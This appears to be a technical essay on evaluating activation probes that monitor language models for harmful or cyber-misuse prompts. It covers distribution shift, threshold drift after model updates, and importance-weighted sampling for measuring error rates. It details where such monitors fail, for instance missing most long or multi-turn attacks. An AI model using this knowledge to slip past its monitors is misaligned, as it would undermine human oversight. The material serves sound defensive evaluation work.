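Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash were meant for a product, where prompts can be far longer than those in most training sets. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on both requests for help with cyberattacks and harmless inputs, using short prompts, conversations of several turns and very long prompts for each. The very long prompts were synthetic combinations of shorter requests and code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

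Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts alone. The ordinary short traffic used to set thresholds included no coding prompts, while the ordinary short traffic in the test set consisted entirely of them.

| Probe | False alarms, short traffic | False alarms, long traffic | Missed, short attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, long attacks |
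|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 63.32% | 99.13% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 5.41% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 35.91% | 87.88% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 29.34% | 1.34% |
| Attention within short windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% |

A validation set of short prompts would have given a researcher almost no help in choosing among the five probes. Their miss rates are between about 9% and 14% on short prompts, but range from 1.34% to 99.13% on long ones.

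The two linear probes are the most informative pair for studying accessibility, because Kramár and colleagues trained them in the same way and they differ only in how they combine token scores. One takes the mean over the whole prompt, while the other takes the highest value of a moving average. The second probe caught over 98% of the long attacks, so a linear readout of single tokens evidently still carried useful information in long prompts. The first probe's miss rate of 99.13% reflects averaging over a very long prompt with a threshold set on short ones, and isn't evidence that the information had disappeared from the activations.

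Taking the highest value has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt has more chances to cross the threshold by accident. Suppose each token of harmless text has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would then trigger it 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but the moving-average probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.01% on short traffic to 13.55% on long traffic. The probe also flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

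Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe that applies attention within short windows did nearly as well without training on long prompts. The improvement for multi-turn attacks was much smaller, and both probes still missed over a quarter of them.

Kramár and colleagues also measured how well choosing by validation loss finds the best version of a probe. They trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Its test loss was lower than that of the version with the median validation loss by 0.008 on average, with a median of 0.003. Another version often did much better on the test data than the chosen one. Some of that gap is luck, but Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation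 data might close part of it.

### One campaign or several sources

Researchers can easily create many shifts with synthetic data, but these may be milder than the shift to real use. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) could compare the two in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe reads the activations of Beam-501B-A23B, a model built by their company, Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network rather than a linear classifier, and it scores every token while keeping a summary of earlier ones. The researchers labelled passages within each conversation as harmful or harmless.

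Much of the data came from a synthetic campaign in which an automated system played the user. Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on one condition from this campaign and tested it on another, for example training on simulated tools and testing on real ones. In five of six comparisons, the score differed by at most 0.012 from that of a probe trained on the same condition it was tested on. In the sixth, it was 0.029 lower. On this evidence, the probe seemed to generalise well.

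The score is a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 10%. If A is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate up to α = 0.1, the score is

½ × [1 + (A − α²/2)/(α − α²/2)],

so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. Alfano and colleagues then compared training on the campaign alone with training on a mixture of campaign conversations, deployment data and conversations from two vendors. The two training sets were about the same size, with 325,469 and 316,228 labelled passages.

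| Probe | Campaign test: campaign training | Campaign test: mixed training | Other sources: campaign training | Other sources: mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| Non-linear, one token at a time | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.774 |
| Attention | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.625 | 0.713 |

For the recurrent probe, the mixture raised the score on deployment and vendor conversations by 0.138 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.148). By the formula, this means its average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 10% rose from 43% to 69%. Its score on campaign conversations fell by 0.007. All three probes gained at least 0.088 on the other sources.

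A researcher with only campaign data would have reported 0.937 and could not have discovered the score of 0.698 on the other sources. Failure to generalise explains only part of the difference. Even after mixed training, the recurrent probe scored 0.836 on the other sources, so those conversations may be harder to classify or have noisier labels. The gain of 0.138 from mixed training is a cleaner measure of what the campaign data lacked, because both versions of the probe were tested on the same conversations.

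Thresholds varied between sources too. For their main probe, trained on all the data, Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that would flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. On the whole test set it flagged 5.44%, close to the target. The sources behind that average were far apart:

| Source | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 97.8% | 2.48% |
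| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Vendor: Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.30% |
| Vendor: Handshake | 98.1% | 9.64% |
| SWE-chat, ordinary coding sessions | – | 0.56% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of nearly 9 points, but the others are precise enough to show real differences. SWE-chat is an outside collection that was not used for training or for setting the thresholds, and the false-positive rate on it was about a ninth of the target. A shift can therefore make a probe look better as well as worse. The 5.44% figure would hold only for a product whose users had the same mixture of conversations.

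The false-positive rate also depended heavily on the surrounding conversation. The probe flagged 0.80% of passages in wholly benign conversations and 21.0% of passages labelled benign in harmful conversations. When Alfano and colleagues read the flagged passages from harmful conversations, many seemed to contain harmful content that the labelling system had missed, so the true false-positive rate on these difficult negatives is probably below 21.0%.

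### When the model changes

A company may replace the language model a probe reads, even if the inputs stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then ran the same prompts through an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in all.

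The false-positive rate changed most when the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, rising from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911 in that comparison, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. The table shows five of them.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
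|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

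(The first column averages the ratios over many random splits of the benign prompts, so the 17.4 is not exactly 15.12/1.01.)

In the last row, the probe lost half its recall without a noticeable change in AUROC. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can move many prompts across a fixed threshold. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the share of benign prompts flagged to about 15%.

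Shire and Kim checked how far this explains the real changes. They rescaled the old benign scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then recalculated the false-positive rate. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons at various layers. Among the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved noticeably, 77.3% were that close, compared with 40.9% when they adjusted only the mean, so the spread of the scores matters as well as their mean.

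These updates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary product. In the first group, Shire and Kim mostly replaced base models with instruction-trained ones, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. The second group was mainly updates to models that were already instruction-trained, and the rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and at least halved in one. One of the two doublings also came from replacing a base model, and in the other the default system prompt changed along with the weights. After each of the four later training steps, the rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times the old rate.

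To reset the threshold, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine comparisons of the first group, the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This required no new labels because someone had already judged the stored prompts benign.

Resetting the threshold did not always restore the old recall. After the Mistral-7B update, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6%. On the second dataset, it was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. These losses had little effect on AUROC, because the part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate contributes at most 0.01 to it. If recall fell from 80% to 40% throughout that region, AUROC would drop by only 0.004.

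The stored prompts also need to resemble the inputs the probe will receive. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose to 1.17 times its old value on general benign prompts and to 2.18 times on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe. A check on general benign prompts alone would have shown only the small increase, so it's worth storing a separate set of hard negatives and measuring both rates after each update.

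### Ranking, threshold and precision

A probe's ranking of inputs held up much better when the model changed than when the inputs changed. The 18 comparisons by Shire and Kim are fairly strong evidence that rankings hold up across models, at least for probes for harmful prompts and models of up to 9 billion parameters. The evidence on changed inputs is more mixed. Many truth probes still ranked answers well on unfamiliar datasets, but the "living room" feature failed in French and campaign training left a large gap on other sources. Transfer seems to depend on whether the training data included something like the new inputs, and a score on the old inputs doesn't measure that.

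Thresholds transferred poorly in both cases, and researchers should assume they need checking after any change. Re-estimating them from unlabelled traffic is risky, because the share of harmful prompts may have changed too. Shire and Kim kept the threshold at the same rank among all traffic scores while the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and on one dataset recall fell to between 21% and 23%.

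Precision carries over least well of the three because it depends on recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence. On the test set of Alfano and colleagues, where 45% of conversations were harmful, the probe's precision was about 93%. With its error rates on deployment data and 1% of conversations harmful, precision would be about 12%. At the same prevalence, the Mistral-7B probe's precision would fall from 28% to 5% after the update, then rise to 26% with the new threshold.

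Live traffic can provide one of these numbers almost for free. The share of all inputs that a probe flags is

g = πT + (1 − π)F,

where π is the prevalence, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. When positives are very rare, g is nearly equal to F. If a probe flags 7% of traffic and at most one input in 1,000 is harmful, its false-positive rate must be between about 6.9% and 7.0%, and nobody has to label anything. Measuring recall still requires labelled positives from current traffic.

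## Sampling hard cases heavily and weighting them back

A researcher can oversample hard negatives in a validation set and still estimate how often the probe errs on natural text. The hard negatives must be drawn at random from that text with known probabilities, and each example must be weighted by the inverse of its selection probability. Survey statisticians have long used this method, and their standard estimator comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*.

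### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Let y_k be 1 if the probe makes a mistake on input k and 0 if it doesn't, and let π_k be the chance that input k enters the sample. The estimated number of mistakes in the whole population is

Ŷ = Σ y_k/π_k,

where the sum runs over the sampled inputs. An input with a one-in-ten chance of selection gets a weight of 10, because for each such input in the sample there are, on average, nine others outside it.

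The online textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* has a short proof that this estimate is unbiased. Let δ_k be 1 if input k is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then Σ δ_k y_k/π_k over the whole population. Only δ_k is random, and its average is π_k, so

E[Ŷ] = Σ π_k y_k/π_k = Σ y_k,

which is the true number of mistakes. Dividing by the size of the population gives the error rate. The weights return every subgroup to its natural share, which removes the bias that comes from wrong shares.

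The proof requires π_k to be above zero for every input. If some inputs can never enter the sample, any mistakes on them are missing from the sum, and no weight can restore them. Any positive chance avoids bias, but inputs with a tiny chance of being sampled get huge weights.

Precision, recall and F1 are ratios, so *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) estimates the numerator and denominator separately with the same weights, then divides. The result can be slightly biased in a small sample but approaches the true value as the sample grows.

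### The three-token phrase with 7,200 labels

In the "World Health Organization" example, which has a million invented positions and a matched-token probe with a threshold of 2.5, a script could label every position. But suppose each label costs money, as it would if a person had to judge the property. The researcher labels all the two-token distractors, a random tenth of the one-token distractors and 5,000 random negatives with no matching token.

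| Group | In the population | Labelled | Weight | Expected flags in the sample | Weighted flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token distractors | 200 | 200 | 1 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| One-token distractors | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 2.7 | 27.0 |
| No tokens matched | 979,790 | 5,000 | 196 | 0.0014 | 0.3 |

The expected weighted count is 59 false positives per million, which is correct. Without the weights, the false-positive rate would look about 80 times too high.

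A simple random sample of 7,200 negatives would contain 0.4 false positives on average, and about 65% of such samples would contain none. Its estimate of the number of false positives per million has a standard error of about 90, compared with 17 for the weighted design. A simple random sample would need about 165,000 labels to match the weighted design.

The same 200 two-token distractors also give a separate false-positive rate for each pattern, such as "World Trade Organization". One validation set can therefore measure both the confusions a researcher worries about and the error rate on natural text.

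### One surprise

Suppose the probe flags one of the 5,000 negatives with no matching token, such as a line from a weather report. That one flag adds 196 to the estimate, raising it from 59 to 255. A labelling mistake in this group would have the same effect.

The group can also add substantial uncertainty even when the researcher finds no flags in it. The usual formula misses this because it estimates a group's variance from the flags found there, so it gives a variance of zero when there are none. Finding no flags among 5,000 negatives only rules out a rate above 0.06%, with 95% confidence, and 0.06% of 979,790 is 587 false positives. The probe's precision could therefore be as low as 0.013 instead of 0.125. To show that this group adds no more than another 59 false positives per million, the researcher would need about 50,000 labels from it.

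*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) has this problem on a small scale. It tests a model that searches police crash reports for pregnancies, using a sample that over-represents reports to which the model assigned a probability between 0.30 and 0.95. The weighted precision is 1, but the sample contains only 27 true negatives, so, as the paper acknowledges, it bounds the false-positive rate only loosely. If the 27 were a simple random sample, the rate could be as high as 10.5%.

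Some researchers cap the largest weights to reduce noise, but this brings back some bias. *PinSieve* (2026) caps weights when it uses labels from random audits to estimate how many bad items a content filter passes automatically. The filter's misses are among the rarely audited items, which have the largest weights, so capping tends to make the estimated miss rate too low.

### Effective sample size

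Unequal weights usually make an average noisier. Kish's effective sample size is a common measure of this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of example i. It equals the number of labels if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. For the 7,200 labels above, it is about 5,200.

That figure makes the weighted design look worse than a simple random sample, although the weighted design estimates the number of false positives much more accurately. The formula depends only on the weights, not on where the errors are, so it helps flag extreme weights but is a poor way to choose between designs.

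A team at Pinterest found both the benefit and the danger of unequal weights. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. They draw each item with a probability proportional to

C^ν (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views and s is a risk score from an existing model. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. A higher γ shifts the sample towards items with high risk scores. With ν = γ = 1, their production samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

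In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the labels. At γ = 4, the effective sample size was about 1% of the labels, and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The sample was so concentrated on high scores that a few low-scoring violations with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

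Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that had become much worse at separating violations from other content. The bias stayed below 0.3%, but the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size hardly changed, so they recommend tracking the number of positives as well.

### Where to put the labels

For a fixed number of labels, the most precise estimate comes from dividing them among the groups in proportion to

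N_s √(p_s(1 − p_s)),

where N_s is the size of group s and p_s is the probe's error rate on it. In the three-token example, this means labelling all 200 two-token distractors, about 4,100 one-token distractors and about 2,900 other negatives. The standard error falls from 17 to 14. But this calculation uses an error rate of 0.00003% for the last group, which nobody would know in advance. If the rate were 0.001%, the best number for that group would be about 5,700. Choosing 5,000 sacrifices a little precision for some protection against a wrong guess.

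A researcher can also choose examples one at a time. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, sample test examples in proportion to the loss they expect on each. If they knew every loss exactly, a single weighted example would give the right answer. In practice they predict the losses with a second model, which they call a surrogate. Each draw removes an example from the pool, so the m-th one gets the weight

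v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1],

where N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels and q_m is the chance with which the method picked that example. If every remaining example is equally likely, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

Kossen and colleagues found that using the tested model's own uncertainty instead of a surrogate did worse than random sampling for an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures. Such a classifier can be confident and wrong, so its worst mistakes rarely enter the sample and have very large weights when they do. A random forest, a different kind of model, was the best surrogate. With full training sets and better surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier image datasets and about half as many on a harder one.

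The same danger applies to sampling by a probe's own score to measure recall. In the three-token example, about 67 of the million positions score above the threshold of 2.5, and about 4,600 more score between 1.5 and 2.5. Labelling all of these would find 99.9% of the targets, while a random sample of the same size would usually contain none. But the other 995,000 positions must be sampled too. If we label 2,500 of them, each label has a weight of about 398, so finding a single target there would cut the estimated recall from 84% to about 2%. Even if we found none, there could still be up to 1,200 missed targets. Sampling by score therefore gives a convincing estimate of recall only if we have another reason to believe that very few targets have low scores.

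Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing some ordinary random sampling into any such design. If a share δ of the draws come from the natural distribution p, so that the sampling distribution becomes

(1 − δ)q + δp,

no example can have more than 1/δ times the weight it would have in a simple random sample. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 10. Mixing also makes the labels more useful for testing a different probe. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for detecting money laundering, the weighted precision and recall of one detector matched the full results exactly. This was because the detector never flagged any of the harmless transactions that the set had thinned out. Another detector might flag some of them, and its estimate would then be much noisier.

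### Uses on language models and neurons

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made the method practical for larger models by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it. Surrogates with 4 or 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification datasets, the typical squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match it. This gain is much smaller than in the three-token example, where the errors are far rarer and easier to locate.

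Berrada and colleagues' method failed once, on a set of film reviews, when they used a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to guide the test of a model of the same size. They inspected the 45 reviews with the highest loss and found that 75% had the wrong label. When they removed the reviews with high loss, the failure disappeared. Sampling likely errors heavily will also turn up many labelling errors, so it makes sense to check these labels twice.

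*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used weighted sampling to test written descriptions of neurons in image models. Earlier studies had mostly shown people the images that activated a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the described concept over all images. They therefore favoured images where the activation was high and a lightweight model detected the concept, but added a small constant to the sampling formula so that other images could also appear. They then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This needed about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy. A similar design would suit probes, with a lightweight text classifier in place of the image model.

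*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a model's outputs instead of its inputs, to estimate how often a given prompt leads to a harmful answer.

### When the sample already exists

Researchers often start with a dataset that nobody drew with known odds. They can still weight it if they know how common each input is in the dataset and in the distribution of interest. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, analyse this for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. The weight of an input x is

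w(x) = p_target(x)/p_sample(x).

Averaging w(x) × loss over the sample distribution cancels p_sample and leaves the average loss over the target distribution. Sugiyama and colleagues prove that cross-validation with these weights is almost unbiased. In their simulated regression task, choosing a setting this way gave a mean test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choice.

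Weighting methods assume that the weights are known and finite, which is rarely true for text. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimating the training and test densities separately and dividing them tends to work poorly, because density estimation is hard. Researchers therefore often weight on one or two attributes they can measure, which corrects only the differences those attributes explain.

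*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), for example, audited add-on instructions for AI agents using a sample in which 40% of add-ons contained scripts, compared with 11.5% of the population. Weighting by source and by the presence of scripts lowered the estimated share with security vulnerabilities from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% found by an automated scan of the full collection. But the sample also over-represented rare kinds of vulnerability, which neither weight corrects for. The two weights were also multiplied, which assumes that scripts are equally common in both sources.

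*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens when researchers use only correctly answered questions to measure whether a model follows its written reasoning. The measure was 0.507 on all questions and about 0.58 on the correctly answered ones. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps removed only a small part of this bias, lowering the measure to 0.564, or 0.555 with a more flexible version of the weighting. The effective sample size was 472 and no weight exceeded 3.83, so the usual diagnostics did not reveal the remaining bias.

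### When weighting fails

The three-token example assumes the researcher knows there are 20,000 one-token distractors per million positions. If the true number were 60,000, the correct weight would be 30 and the count would be 113 instead of 59. For a phrase, a script can count each group, but for something like "harmless requests that sound dangerous", a researcher would first have to estimate the frequency from a random sample of traffic, and the final interval should include the uncertainty in that estimate.

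Handwritten distractors, such as "World Copper Organization", have no known natural frequency and no selection probability. Giving them the total weight of all two-token distractors would assume that the probe is equally likely to flag real and invented ones. Handwritten distractors can still expose a fault in the probe, but their false-positive rate has to be reported separately.

The most serious problem is a kind of hard negative that nobody thought of. If it occurs in the text being sampled, it falls into the last group and could be selected, so the estimate is still unbiased, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose this kind makes up one in 10,000 of that group and the probe flags it every time. The true count would be 157 false positives per million, but about 61% of samples would contain no example of it and give an estimate near 59, and most of the others would give 255 or more.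 If the text came only from English websites, an unexpected failure on French text could not appear in any sample.

### What to report

Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items, weights, labels and labelling instructions from every daily run, so that anyone on the team can later trace a surprising figure. A published probe score needs a shorter record. For one possible result in the three-token example, it could look like this:

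| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Distribution of interest | One million random token positions from a named collection of web text |
| Prevalence | 10 targets per million |
| Sampling rule | All targets and two-token distractors, a random 1 in 10 one-token distractors, a random 1 in 196 other negatives |
| Targets flagged | 8 of 10 |
| Two-token distractors flagged | 32 of 200, with separate counts for the three patterns |
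| One-token distractors flagged | 3 of 2,000 |
| Other negatives flagged | 0 of 5,000 |
| Weighted estimate | 62 false positives per million, for a precision of 0.11 |
| 95% interval, one-token and two-token distractors | 38 to 120 false positives per million |
| 95% upper limit, other negatives | 587 false positives per million |
| Handwritten distractors | 41 of 100 flagged, not included in the weighted estimate |

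The limit for the other negatives has its own row because a single interval from the usual formula would leave it out.
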